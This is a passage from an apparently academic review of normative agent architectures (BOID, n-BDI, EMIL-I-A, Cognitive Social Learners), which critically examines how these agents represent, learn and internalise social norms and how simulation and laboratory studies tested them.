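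Criado and colleagues also tested the design in simulated fires. A firefighter agent without the norm saved nearly all the victims who could be saved but survived 22% of the time. One that left whenever fire filled more than a fixed share of the neighbouring squares saved 81% and survived 79% of the time. An n-BDI firefighter that gave equal weight to its own life and the victims' saved 88% and survived 77% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives the n-BDI agent a success score of 67%, against 63% for the fixed rule. But the n-BDI agent also used its distance from the door and from the victims, which the fixed rule did not, so the small improvement may come from better information rather than from reasoning about norms.

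### BOID and the psychology of socialisation

Neumann's main complaint is that BOID's obligations are fixed from outside and cannot arise within the agent. The society that supposedly issues them appears nowhere in the architecture, and nothing that happens between agents creates a new one. (BOID's control loop does include a step that updates all four components, but Broersen and colleagues do not describe how the agent would acquire an obligation.)

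Neumann contrasts this with moral development in children. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked children whether a man should steal medicine to save his wife's life if he could not afford it. Younger children tended to answer that the police would catch him. Some older children argued that the value of life justified breaking the rule against stealing. These older children had found a principle behind the competing obligations, whereas a BOID agent can only check which obligation has the lower number. Neumann doubts that reinforcement learning could supply this ability either, because finding such a principle requires new concepts, not just new values for old actions.

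BOID's division of the agent also reminds Neumann of older theories. Freud separated a person's drives from a super-ego that contains society's moral code, and the sociologist Émile Durkheim described an egoistic part of the person and a social part that society imposes. Neumann prefers the self-determination theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who distinguish four ways of following a rule:

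- External regulation: someone exercises only because others reward or punish them.
- Introjection: they exercise to feel proud or avoid feeling ashamed.
- Identification: they exercise because they value their health.
- Integration: exercising has become part of who they are.

Neumann places BOID at introjection, since its obligations are neither purely external pressure nor the agent's own desires. BOID's designers consider an agent autonomous if it can violate norms, while Deci and Ryan consider people autonomous when they act on norms that have become their own. Neumann therefore proposes that obligations move into the desires component as they become more salient.

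The complaint about where obligations come from is justified, because internalisation is a process and BOID does not explain it, although Neumann accepts that its designers were not trying to. The comparison with introjection is less convincing, because introjection works through pride and shame, and BOID has neither. A social BOID agent follows an obligation without taking sanctions into account, much like a person with a normative goal.

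Moving obligations into an agent's desires would make it lose track of why it wanted to comply, much as a vegetarian who comes to dislike meat may lose track of why they gave it up. An agent that stores the obligation separately can delete it when the norm changes.

### A social core in place of BDI

Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014), in *From Autistic to Social Agents*, argue that agents should be designed to be social from the start, because no extra component will solve the problem. BDI describes a lone reasoner pursuing practical goals, and adding norms to it produces an asocial agent with a social module attached.

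One example is an academic who has to review a conference paper by 25 November. The work takes a lot of time and the penalty for lateness is minimal, so reviewers who weighed the time against the penalty would often be late. But reviewers generally deliver on time. They want to be respectable members of the committee, and they follow the norm because it is a norm, as long as most other reviewers do. A partner's stay in hospital excuses a late review, but a party usually does not.

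Dignum and colleagues propose replacing BDI's core with four basic motives taken from the psychologist David McClelland: achievement, power, affiliation and avoidance. They argue that most BDI agents use only achievement, and only for practical goals. Their agent would also identify with groups, rank its values and keep a simple model of the people it deals with. It would deliberate at length only when the situation called for it, as when buying a house, rather than run through one fixed reasoning cycle. At half past twelve, it would go to the canteen out of habit and because its colleagues go.

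The reviewer example does not show that BDI has to be replaced. A programmer could give a BDI agent a reason to be punctual by giving it a desire for its colleagues' respect and a belief that they meet their deadlines. Dignum and colleagues keep beliefs, goals and plans within their larger scheme, and accept that many applications do not need all of its social parts. They also offered a vision, with no working program to compare with BDI agents.

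The objection to the reasoning cycle is harder to answer. In a standard BDI agent, motives affect reasoning when the agent generates its options. A person's wish to belong also affects which options come to mind and whether they stop to think at all. Adding an obligations component does not remove this difference.

### What later designs changed

Several designs address Neumann's point about fixed obligations. The 2014 version of n-BDI learns norms from experts' messages while it is running, and gives up a norm once the experts rate its importance at zero. But the experts supply both the norm and its salience, so the agent still receives its obligations ready-made. (EMIL-I-A, the agent of Andrighetto and colleagues, works out norms and their salience from what it observes.)

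*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes an agent that forms normative beliefs from what people tell it. New instructions often contradict old ones or add exceptions, so the agent infers which actions are currently permissible and checks its plans against these beliefs before acting. This design makes its norms easy to revise, but the agent cannot knowingly break one because it never carries out a plan that its normative beliefs rule out. It also treats obligations as mere permissions, so if a patient says it must share her medical records with her children, it forms no intention to share them.

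In Nu-BDI's main example, an emergency plan involves isolating a dangerous area, evacuating people to another one and rerouting traffic. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the agent rules out evacuating people there but can use the plan with any other destination. Meneguzzi and colleagues still let the agent violate norms selectively when it could not otherwise reach its goal. A selfish BOID agent is less discriminating, since it breaks a norm whenever a desire conflicts with it.

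*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) addresses the fixed order of priorities. A human controller, rather than the agent, decides how strictly the agent complies and can change the setting later, for example to allow more risk during an urgent rescue. Glaze and Inclezan intend the software mainly for policymakers, who can simulate how agents with different attitudes to compliance would behave and then revise the rules.

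Neumann also noted that BOID agents have no emotions. In *Normative Emotional Agents* (2020), Argente, Del Val and colleagues proposed extending BDI to include them. A taxi driver who jumps the queue at a rank may feel ashamed when the other drivers shun him, and may eventually adopt a private norm of complying. Another driver might enjoy the extra income and adopt a private norm of putting his own profits first. Argente and colleagues count both as internalisation, but the second driver has not internalised a social norm, since the other drivers demand the opposite.

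BOID also treats its obligations as valid, whereas people are often wrong about the rules. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) provides a notation that separates an obligation from an agent's belief in it. The notation can describe a smoker who wrongly believes that a restaurant allows smoking, and it can make a norm depend on what someone believes, such as a duty to call an ambulance if you think a person is badly hurt. It cannot express an obligation to believe something, such as a duty to assume that a stranger is innocent.

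## Norm salience and the EMIL-I-A agent

Unlike a BOID agent, which starts with its obligations in place, EMIL-A has to work out for itself which norms its group follows. It is a BDI-type agent from a European research project on how norms emerge. EMIL-I-A (EMIL Internalizer Agent) can also internalise those norms. It is the most explicit BDI-type model of internalisation, because its designers specify when a norm becomes internalised, when it ceases to be, and how the agent behaves differently while it is. All of this depends on norm salience, how active and important the agent perceives a norm to be in its group.

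### From an observation to a goal

Suppose the coffee robot enters a café with no rule about queueing in its program. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes how an EMIL-A agent could acquire one. The robot first has to hear a statement with "must", "must not" or "may", or a judgment such as "it is rude to push in". Seeing people queue, or hearing someone remark that Paul queues, is not enough. The robot then stores a candidate belief that one must queue and starts to look out for people queueing. Once the robot has seen enough people queue, the candidate becomes a normative belief. If it sees no more queueing for a fixed time, it discards the candidate.

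Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, set the threshold for recognising a norm at two normative messages and ten acts that comply with the norm or defend it. The messages count only if they come from agents that cooperate before they punish others. Because the robot needs both messages and acts, it will not treat putting milk in coffee as a norm when people do it without telling others they must. It will also ignore a customer who insists that everyone must hum in line if nobody does.

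From there the norm goes through five steps:

1. The robot forms three beliefs: a norm requires queueing, the norm applies to robots, and customers punish anyone who pushes in.
2. It forms a normative goal of queueing if it expects this to serve a goal it already has, such as avoiding punishment.
3. It estimates how likely punishment is from what it has experienced and seen. In the version that Andrighetto and colleagues tested in 2010, the agent violates the norm if the probability is 30% or lower.
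4. The goal that wins becomes an intention, and the robot acts on it. It may also punish others who push in.
5. Under certain conditions it internalises the norm, which means that it skips the third step and queues automatically.

(The published formula for the chance of punishment divides unpunished defectors by all defectors, which gives the chance of getting away with it. The program presumably uses the remainder.)

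Until the fifth step, the robot complies to avoid punishment. The enforcement in the fourth step is unusual among normative agents. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists EMIL-A as one of the few with an explicit mechanism for it.

### How the agent measures salience

Villatoro and colleagues, who designed EMIL-I-A, use "sanction" more narrowly than usual. In their terms, *punishment* only imposes a cost, while a *sanction* also tells the offender that the behaviour broke a norm. A barista who charges the robot double for pushing in is punishing it, and the punishment becomes a sanction if the barista also says "there's a queue here".

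At each time step the agent updates the norm's salience, which runs from 0 to 1:

Sal(t) = Sal(t−1) + [1 / (α × φ)] × (C + 0.33 O − 0.66 N + 0.33 P + 0.99 S + 0.99 E)

- C is the agent's own behaviour: +0.99 if it complied and −0.99 if it violated the norm.
- O is the number of times it saw others comply.
- N is the number of violations that went unpunished.
- P is the number of punishments and S the number of sanctions that it saw, received or carried out.
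- E is the number of times someone explicitly invoked the norm.
- α is the number of neighbours the agent can observe.
- φ is a constant that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot has ten neighbours and has just recognised the norm, which gives it a starting salience of 0.5 in the 2015 version of the model. The robot queues, and so do six of the others. Four push in: two get away with it, one pays double without explanation, and one pays double and gets told off. Another customer remarks that people have to queue here. The designers give no number for φ, so let it be 4:

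0.99 + 6 × 0.33 − 2 × 0.66 + 0.33 + 0.99 + 0.99 = 3.96

0.5 + 3.96 / (10 × 4) ≈ 0.60

If all four had got away with it and nobody had mentioned the norm, salience would have risen only to about 0.51.

The weights have consequences that the designers do not discuss. One unpunished violation cancels two acts of compliance. So if nobody enforces or mentions a norm, and we ignore the agent's own behaviour, salience rises only when more than two thirds of the neighbours comply. A sanctioned violation raises salience three times as much as an act of compliance. A group that keeps breaking a rule and being sanctioned will therefore make the norm seem more important than a group that quietly follows it. This may be realistic, since reminders draw attention to a rule, but it makes salience a poor measure of how well established a norm is.

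The agent's own compliance also counts, whatever the motive. Each time a robot queues only to avoid a fine, it adds 0.99 to the sum, which helps bring it to the point where it would queue without the threat of a fine.

The designers took the order of the weights from a 1990 psychology study of littering. The weights are multiples of 0.33, so they are little more than ranks of one, two and three.

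In the 2015 version, the agent internalises a norm when the norm's salience is 1 and the agent's calculation has produced the same decision ten times in a row. A different decision resets the count. The agent drops an internalised norm only when its salience has fallen to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient. If the robot's ten neighbours all started pushing in without being punished while it went on queueing, the salience of the queueing norm would fall by 0.14 per step and reach 0 on the eighth step.

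The requirement for a rival norm prevents the agent from switching back and forth between two norms of similar salience. But taken literally, it means that an agent with only one norm for a situation could never drop it, even if all other agents had.

### Cooperation after punishment ends

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the agent in 2010 on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each simulation had 100 agents. Ten were *educators*, which held a norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The other 90 were a varying mix of internalisers and *strategic* agents, which were Q-learners with no representation of norms. In every step, agents were paired at random from the whole population, played, and could then pay 1 unit to take 4 from a partner that had defected. The results are averages over 25 runs.

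The experimenters controlled how often an attempt to punish could succeed. They used five schedules: a constant probability, a steady rise, a steady fall, a drop from 1 to 0 at step 600, and a jump from 0 to 1 at step 600.

When punishment gradually became less likely, the strategic agents began to defect, and cooperation lasted longer the more internalisers there were. A sudden drop produced the same pattern. Internalisers needed about 600 steps to internalise the norm, so punishment ended just as they finished. They kept cooperating for longer when there were many of them. When there were few, the many unpunished defections reduced the norm's salience until the internalisers started calculating again, and without punishment the calculation favoured defecting. In a separate comparison, where punishment became steadily more likely, groups with more internalisers also punished less often,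 which saved everyone money.

The two-thirds rule explains much of this. An EMIL-I-A agent can still follow a norm once punishment is impossible, but the norm's salience falls if more than about a third of the population defects, however firmly the rest have internalised it. Messages from the educators would raise that limit somewhat.

Andrighetto and colleagues nevertheless advise against a population of only internalisers. They argue that internalisers need some strategic or calculating agents to interrupt their automatic compliance when the norm no longer applies. The formula supports this argument. If everyone complies automatically, salience stays at 1, nobody recalculates, and the group keeps following the norm even if it has become useless or harmful. The simulation does not include such a case, because mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is always best for the group.

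A bigger weakness is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of internalising a norm from the effect of knowing about it. The internalisers have the norm from the start, while the Q-learners are never given it, and no population contains agents that know the norm but cannot internalise it. Andrighetto and colleagues left such agents out on the grounds that internalisers behave the same way until they internalise the norm, but this leaves no comparison for their behaviour afterwards.

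The internalisers are also more cautious. With the usual payoffs, defecting on a cooperator has an expected payoff of 5 − 4p, where p is the chance of punishment. This exceeds the payoff of 3 for cooperating whenever p is below 50%, but an internaliser complies as soon as p exceeds 30%. Between 30% and 50%, it therefore cooperates where a good learner would defect, and this difference has nothing to do with internalisation.

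### What a sanction adds to a punishment

Villatoro and colleagues instead give each agent two drives that together determine how likely it is to cooperate. The self-interested drive moves towards whatever action has just increased the agent's payoff, and the normative drive grows with the norm's salience. Agents that have recognised the norm sanction defectors, while the others punish them.

With a fine of 3, defecting on a cooperator pays 2 and cooperating pays 3, yet punishment alone failed to establish cooperation. Sanctions of the same size succeeded, given ten agents that held the norm at the start. They were also much cheaper. At a fine of 5, punishment cost the society 24.4 units per step and sanctions 7.9. (Villatoro and colleagues call this a 32% reduction, but 7.9 is 32% of 24.4, so the saving is about two thirds.)

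The experimenters then let agents raise the fine when the number of defectors rose and lower it when the number fell. Costs fell to 10.9 and 4.3. Under punishment, this produced a cycle in which fines drove defectors to cooperate, the fines came down, and defecting became advantageous again. Groups that used sanctions maintained a high level of cooperation after 200 newcomers who always defected had joined, whereas 100 were enough to make cooperation collapse in groups that used punishment.

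Some of this advantage is built in, because the designers gave sanctions three times the weight of punishments in the salience formula, and salience drives cooperation. The simulation shows how a message could make fines cheaper, but experiments are needed to test whether it works that way in people.

### A market with two norms

In 2015 the designers moved EMIL-I-A to a simulated online market. Fifty agents own services, such as computing time, and need services that others own. Providing a service keeps the owner busy for a while, so a selfish agent asks for help and never gives any. The quality of a service falls as more clients use it. The two competing norms are "always share when asked" and "share only if you can still offer high quality".

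The designers changed the conditions several times during a run of 20,000 steps to see whether the agents would switch norms:

| Steps | Clients a service can handle well | Quality that clients need | Norm that agents internalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | Unlimited | High | Always share |
| 2,000–5,000 | 3 | High | Share only at high quality |
| 5,000–15,000 | 3 | Low | Always share |
| 15,000–20,000 | 3 | High | Share only at high quality |

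The agents switched each time. They did less well in a simpler trial that kept capacity at three clients and demand for quality high. The quality norm was the right one in that trial, but it usually did not spread to a majority of the agents. An agent that shares a high-quality service complies with both norms, so the wrong norm stayed salient. The designers acknowledge that this overlap makes the results hard to interpret and want to repeat the work with norms that do not overlap.

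They also replaced EMIL-I-A agents with Q-learners, ten at a time. The share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents, because the Q-learners asked for services and did not share their own. As in 2010, the experiment had no group that knew the norms but could not internalise them. The Q-learners also never punished anyone, so replacing EMIL-I-A agents with them removed the norms' enforcers too.

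Some agents have to know the norms at the start. When none did, no agent recognised a norm, but five agents out of fifty who knew them were enough. In another trial, 60 agents were arranged in a ring, and each observed only its six nearest neighbours. Different parts of the ring had different needs, and two norms coexisted in different neighbourhoods.

The market also had urgent events, which allow an agent to break an internalised norm. For example, a driver should stop at a green light to let an ambulance through, and an agent in the market should sometimes share a service even if its quality has dropped. The designers give each event a salience, and the agent acts on the event if it is more salient than the norm. This worked, but nearby agents counted every emergency response as an unpunished violation, so frequent emergencies lowered the norm's salience and agents went back to calculating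 whether to comply. People who see a driver make way for an ambulance do not conclude that traffic lights matter less. EMIL-I-A has normative beliefs, so it could in principle represent an exception to a rule, but its salience formula does not account for exceptions.

### An end or only a habit

The designers set every threshold by hand, including the ten repetitions, the 30% risk limit and the salience of an ambulance. They say that laboratory experiments should test the conditions for internalising. The program also leaves out part of their theory. In 2010, Andrighetto and colleagues proposed five factors that favour internalisation, but the program includes only salience and saved computation. The other three are a norm's fit with the agent's existing beliefs and norms, its unexpected benefits, and its usefulness in solving problems that often arise under time pressure.

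Internalising a norm may not even save the agent time. The agent no longer weighs costs and benefits, but it still updates the norm's salience, and the designers concede that their experiments do not show a time saving.

The designers claim to have implemented only the first of the theory's three levels of internalisation, in which the agent complies because it believes the norm exists. But the agent complies automatically, without making a decision, which is what distinguishes the deepest level in their theory.

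This matters because saving computation is a reason to form a habit. A driver might work out ten times that stopping at a red light is cheaper than risking a fine, and from then on stop without thinking. She has stored the answer to a calculation about fines. Similarly, an EMIL-I-A agent has the same payoffs as before and has only stopped consulting them. If something interrupts the routine, it returns to a calculation in which complying has no value except to avoid punishment. In Morris and Cushman's terms, the norm has removed an option from consideration without changing the agent's reward.

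EMIL-I-A's routine compliance is arguably more than a habit because it depends on salience, or how important a norm seems to the agent. A driver's habit does not depend on whether the rule is still in force, but EMIL-I-A forms a routine only when a norm's salience is at its maximum, and it keeps checking that salience afterwards. When fines end, the agent keeps complying as long as enough others do, and it can stop when the group has abandoned the norm. Bicchieri's conditional norm-followers behave similarly.

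But this only shows that a belief about the norm controls when the agent acts from habit. For compliance to have become an end for the agent, it would have to count for something when the agent does calculate, and in EMIL-I-A it does not. The normative drive in the 2011 model comes closer, since a salient norm makes cooperation more likely even if defecting has a higher payoff. That model doesn't specify a point at which a norm becomes internalised, but it does give the norm its own weight in the agent's decisions.

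The published rule requires the agent to make the same decision ten times in a row, but does not specify that the decision must be to comply. Taken literally, the rule would make an agent start following a highly salient norm after calculating ten times in a row that it should violate it. This is probably an oversight, but such an agent would be a better example of internalisation than the one the designers had in mind, because it would be complying against its own interest.

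### Tests with people

According to *Construct Validity and Theoretical Embeddedness of Agent-based Models of Normative Behaviour*, models of norms are particularly hard to check against evidence because they try to reproduce general phenomena, such as people conforming locally while groups differ globally. The most direct test of salience, in *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013), used a laboratory game that 144 students in Valencia played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool.

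In rounds 11 to 20, some groups could pay to punish members. Others could send a message stating how much one should contribute, with a choice of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was what one should do, or that there would be consequences. A third set of groups could do both, which the experimenters call a sanction. Then they removed these options. Average contributions were as follows:

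| | Rounds 1–10, before | Rounds 16–20, with the option | Rounds 21–30, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishment only** | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| **Message only** | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| **Sanction** | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Sanctions worked best while they were available, and players in the punishment groups punished one another nearly six times as often as those in the sanction groups. This supports the central claim of the 2011 simulation. The last column bears on internalisation. After the options ended, the sanction groups contributed more than twice as much as the punishment groups, so the norm had some lasting effect. But their contributions had also fallen by more than a third, to roughly their starting level. Ten rounds of sanctions did not make contributing an end in itself for most players, though that is a short time to internalise a norm.

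The messages also may not have worked by invoking a norm. Players who could use sanctions mostly chose the reason that everyone would be better off, rather than the one about what people should do. The messages also named an amount, which would help a group coordinate even if nobody felt any obligation.

The experimenters ran the same game with simulated agents whose choices depended on payoffs and salience. The patterns were similar, except that the agents' cooperation declined faster than the students' once enforcement ended. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people may try to resist the decline for a while. An agent that had internalised the norm would also resist it, but the simulated agents could not internalise norms, so the study did not test EMIL-I-A's conditions.

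More recent evidence suggests that people do read punishment as a message. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid bystanders to punish selfish players, and the punished players then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that a profit motive undermines what punishment communicates about the punisher's motives and the group's norms. As a crude safeguard, the 2010 version of EMIL-I-A ignores punishment by agents that do not cooperate themselves, but it would give full weight to punishment by a cooperator motivated by money.

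In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) added salience to a model that learns from both the payoffs it received and those it could have received. They compared its behaviour with that of 625 people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network for 52 rounds. The model reproduced the fall in cooperation from 60% to about 35% and how widely individuals differed by the end. The researchers estimated its parameters from the same experiments, so this shows that the model can fit the data, which is easier than predicting them. *Social norm dynamics in a behavioral epidemic model* (2024) extends the approach to vaccination but has not yet been tested in the laboratory.

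Learning from payoffs alone is a rival explanation that fits similar data about as well. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues discuss work by Horita and others, who found that a model-free learner with no information about its neighbours' choices matched human play roughly as accurately as a rule for copying cooperative neighbours. This may be because players in these games can infer their neighbours' choices from the payoffs, so a learner that tracks only payoffs gets the same information indirectly. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues suggest designing games in which payoffs do not reveal others' choices. People who follow norms could still respond to what they saw and heard in such games, but a learner that tracks only payoffs could not infer what others did.

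## Learning norms within a BDI agent

In the experiments with EMIL-I-A, some agents knew norms and others used Q-learning. *Cognitive Social Learners* (Beheshti, Ali and Sukthankar, 2015) combines the two approaches in one agent. Its architecture, CSL, learns which norms are in force from fines and other consequences, and uses this knowledge to revise a BDI agent's beliefs and desires.

Beheshti and colleagues wanted to combine two research traditions. Cognitive models such as EMIL describe one agent's reasoning in detail but cover the spread of a norm through a population in less detail. In game-based models, agents play repeated games and learn from the payoffs, and researchers say that a norm has emerged once all the agents settle on the same action. These agents cannot distinguish a norm from a strategy that happens to earn a good payoff. Beheshti (2014) adds in *Normative Agents for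 Real-world Scenarios* that one type of interaction model is unlikely to explain everything that happens in a human group.

(Beheshti and colleagues also complain that EMIL agents blindly obey every norm they recognise. That is not true of the version that Andrighetto and colleagues tested in 2010, which breaks a norm when the risk of punishment is low.)

### One pass through the loop

An example is a park visitor who has some rubbish and could drop it on the grass. As in n-BDI, every belief, desire and norm has a degree of certainty. Some beliefs are about the visitor's own state, such as a happiness of 50, and always have a certainty of 1. Others are about the effects of actions, such as the belief, with a certainty of 0.30, that littering bothers other people. Desires can be positive or negative. An aversion to paying a fine, for example, is negative.

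Each turn runs as follows:

1. The visitor adds up the certainties of the desires for and against littering. If the desires for happiness and for saving effort weigh more than the aversions to paying a fine and to being seen, it forms an intention to litter.
2. The certainty of its strongest intention sets the payoffs of a small game, which it plays with a nearby visitor. The game determines what it does.
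3. It acts, and its personal values change. Littering raises its happiness and makes the park less usable. It also costs reputation if anyone is near, and a fine if that person is a punisher. These changes supply the reward for Q-learning, in which the states are the current payoffs of the game, sorted into bands.
4. The outcome changes the certainty of the norms, which all start at zero. If the visitor has just paid a fine, the norm "littering is forbidden, on pain of a fine" gains a fixed amount.
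5. The norms change the visitor's beliefs and desires, and the next turn begins.

(The published pseudocode updates the Q-table only after the table has converged. Taken literally, learning could never start, so the condition is probably the wrong way round.)

In the game, let L be the visitor's payoff for littering and N its payoff for not littering. The designer adds a fixed bonus, a or b, whenever both players do the same thing:

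| | Neighbour litters | Neighbour does not litter |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitor litters** | L + a | L |
| **Visitor does not litter** | N | N + b |

Suppose L is 0.6, N is 0.4 and both bonuses are 0.3. Beside a tidy neighbour, the visitor gets 0.7 for not littering and 0.6 for littering, so it keeps its rubbish. Beside a litterer, it gets 0.9 for littering and 0.4 for not littering, so it litters. Because the bonuses reward copying the neighbour, whatever the neighbour does, the game alone would spread bad habits as readily as good ones. Any preference for tidiness has to come from the other steps.

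The fifth step has three update rules:

- New certainty of a belief = f(certainty of the norm, old certainty of the belief)
- New strength of a positive desire = f(certainty of the norm, old strength), if there is a reward
- New strength of a negative desire = f(certainty of the norm, old strength), if there is a sanction

Beheshti and colleagues leave f to the user, and it can differ from rule to rule.

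### From a fine to an aversion

Their worked example uses the third rule. A visitor has just paid a fine for littering. Its certainty that a norm forbids littering is 0.75, and its aversion to paying a fine is 0.55. The function takes the larger of the two numbers, up to a limit of 1:

min(max(0.75, 0.55), 1) = 0.75

The aversion rises from 0.55 to 0.75. This could change the visitor's behaviour. Suppose its desire for happiness is 0.6, its desire to save effort is 0.5 and its aversion to being seen is 0.4. Before the update, the desires in favour of littering add up to 1.1 and those against to 0.95, so the visitor intends to litter. Afterwards, the desires against add up to 1.15, so it no longer intends to litter.

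If f instead took the average of the two numbers, the aversion would rise only to 0.65. The desires against littering would then add up to 1.05, and the visitor would still intend to litter after the same fine. Beheshti and colleagues do not report which functions they used in their experiments or the size of the bonuses, so it is hard to know how much their results depend on these choices.

The function f also determines what happens when fines end. Suppose the visitor's certainty about the norm then falls to 0.2. If f takes the larger number, the aversion can never fall, so it stays at 0.75. If f takes the average, the aversion drops to about 0.48 at the next update and the visitor starts littering again. Only the first agent would look as if it had internalised the norm, though the two differ only in f, which the architecture does not specify.

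Neither has internalised the norm against littering, because an agent that refrains from littering to avoid a fine is not following the norm for its own sake. CSL takes its norm format from Criado and colleagues, but in their model a prohibition on smoking raises the agent's aversion to smoking itself. A CSL designer could do something similar by giving the agent an aversion to littering that the norm strengthens.

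The rule for beliefs is more promising. With the same function, the visitor's certainty that littering bothers people would rise from 0.30 to 0.75. A visitor who disliked bothering people would then have a reason other than fines to be tidy. The belief rule is also the only one of the three that requires no reward or sanction. But tidiness would still be only a means to an end, so the visitor would not object to littering in a park that nobody else used.

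CSL agents also need little evidence to recognise a norm. Any certainty above zero counts as recognition, so one fine is enough, whereas EMIL-A requires both normative messages and examples of compliance. In Villatoro and colleagues' terms, a CSL agent learns from punishment alone, since nobody tells it that it has broken a rule.

### The park study

Beheshti and colleagues simulated a park with 1,000 visitors who wandered at random. They could litter, recycle, feed the animals, walk on the grass or do nothing. A fifth of them were punishers, who fined anyone they saw littering, feeding the animals or walking on the grass. Recycling in front of others improved a visitor's reputation.

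The visitors chose from 24 possible norms. Each combined one of three types (obligation, prohibition or permission) with one of four actions and either a reward or a sanction. The list therefore included absurd norms, such as an obligation to litter.

The experimenters counted a visitor as behaving normatively if more than 90 of its last 100 actions were recycling or refraining from one of the three bad behaviours. They compared CSL with two simpler versions and averaged the results over 20 runs:

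- The BDI-only version had no game and no Q-learning, and acted directly on its intentions.
- The learning-only version played the game and used Q-learning, but had no beliefs, desires or explicit norms.

A larger share of agents behaved normatively in the CSL version than in either of the other two. Recycling rose sharply only among CSL agents, and their bad behaviour levelled off.

Beheshti and colleagues built the two simpler versions by removing parts of CSL, though they present them as stand-ins for published architectures, n-BDI and a social learning model from 2007. They gave the BDI-only version CSL's method of recognising norms because the published description of n-BDI was not detailed enough to reproduce it. The experiment therefore does not show that CSL outperforms either published architecture as originally designed.

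Comparing CSL with its reduced versions gives better evidence that it needs both of its halves, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of Q-learning. The BDI-only version left out both the game and Q-learning, so it also lacked the bonus for copying a neighbour. No version kept the game and the BDI components without Q-learning. CSL's advantage over the BDI-only version might therefore come from imitation, with learning contributing little.

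Beheshti and colleagues also describe the norms as emerging from the bottom up, which is an overstatement. Two hundred punishers enforced three of the prohibitions from the first step, and a fixed formula rewarded recycling, so the visitors had to discover rules the designers had already put in force. That ability is useful, but it differs from a group developing its own norm.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms in simulated societies of language-model agents, criticises two common research methods. Some researchers treat convergence on one behaviour as proof that a norm has emerged. Others build norms into the agent's architecture, which shows that the agent can follow norms but limits what anyone can infer about how norms arise. The park study has both problems. The 2026 study instead treats emergence as a process with several dimensions, sets no single threshold for it,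 and removes social learning and social selection (reputation and partner choice) one at a time.

Beheshti and colleagues' results do not distinguish visitors who followed a norm from visitors who feared a fine or copied their neighbours. The researchers could have partly addressed this without a new experiment. Their program stores each visitor's certainty about each norm, so they could have reported whether tidy visitors were more certain that littering was forbidden. They could also have removed the punishers halfway through.

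### The smoke-free campus

The second study compared CSL with data about real people. The University of Central Florida surveyed its students in autumn 2011, before its campus went smoke-free, and again in autumn 2012. The researchers started their simulation from the first survey and tried to predict the second.

The main comparison was with a model designed for this campus, presented in *A Normative Agent-based Model for Predicting Smoking Cessation Trends* (Beheshti and Sukthankar, 2014). The model gave each simulated student a score from 0 to 100, a weighted average of personal values, the influence of friends, and things the student saw on campus, such as people smoking, cigarette butts and no-smoking signs. A student with a score above 90 was a non-smoker, and one between 50 and 90 was willing to attend classes on how to quit. Beheshti and Sukthankar set the thresholds and weights by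 hand.

This lightweight model also used Q-learning to decide whether a student paid attention to something like an anti-smoking banner. The reward was (regret + health − 2 × hedonism) / 200. A student with values of 60 for regret, 70 for health and 40 for hedonism would get 0.25, while a more hedonistic student might get a negative reward and learn to ignore banners, assuming that ignoring a banner earns nothing. As published, however, the formula gives the same reward for both choices, which would leave nothing to learn. When Beheshti and Sukthankar removed parts of the model, these influences from the surroundings mattered least and personal values mattered most.

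The 2015 study compared three models' predictions with the survey:

| | Students who smoke | Smokers willing to attend classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey, autumn 2012** | 5.4% | 46.4% |
| **CSL** | 5.59% | 44.6% |
| **Lightweight model** | 5.63% | 44.34% |
| **BDI-only version** | 6.01% | 31.33% |

CSL and the lightweight model did equally well for practical purposes. Their predictions on the second question differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the lightweight model's prediction had shifted by a tenth of a point since the 2014 paper. This is a good result for CSL, which is a general architecture, whereas the lightweight model was made for the task. The BDI-only version underestimated willingness to attend classes by 15 points.

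However, the test was easier than it looks. The students' level of regret came from a question in the first survey about whether smokers were interested in a programme to help them quit. The models had to predict how many smokers would say in the second survey that they were likely to take such classes. The BDI-only version presumably had the same information and still predicted inaccurately, so the information did not guarantee success. But neither paper compares its model with the simplest forecast, that nothing would change in a year.

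The study also has little bearing on how CSL learns from fines. In its first year, the campus policy relied on recommendations, with penalties planned for later. A student might also have wanted to quit for health reasons, without regard to any norm.

Finally, Beheshti and colleagues tested whether each model's simulated students reproduced a finding from research on smokers, that people are more likely to intend to quit if they think others disapprove of smoking. The regression coefficients for this relationship were 0.22 for CSL, 0.001 for the lightweight model and −0.01 for the BDI-only version. They conclude that CSL agents take social disapproval into account and that CSL models the emergence of norms more realistically.

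There are several reasons to doubt this:

- With a single predictor, a standardised coefficient of 0.22 means that perceived disapproval accounts for about 5% of the variation in the intention to quit.
- The table's caption refers to the social *acceptability* of smoking, whereas the text refers to its *unacceptability*. If the caption were right, students who thought smoking more acceptable would have been keener to quit, the opposite of the finding in people.
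- The table gives a p-value of 0.007 for the coefficient of 0.001. A correlation that small would need about seven million observations to reach that level, and the campus model had about 47,000 students. At least one column is probably mislabelled.
- The measure of disapproval does not measure what students thought others expected. It uses the model's value for individualism, which according to the 2014 paper came from asking students whether breathing smoke-free air on campus was a right.

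The last problem is the most serious for a theory of norms. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on beliefs about other people, but the survey question covered only the student's own opinion. Someone may believe in a right to smoke-free air and also think that nobody else minds smoking.

### Other ways to add learning to a BDI program

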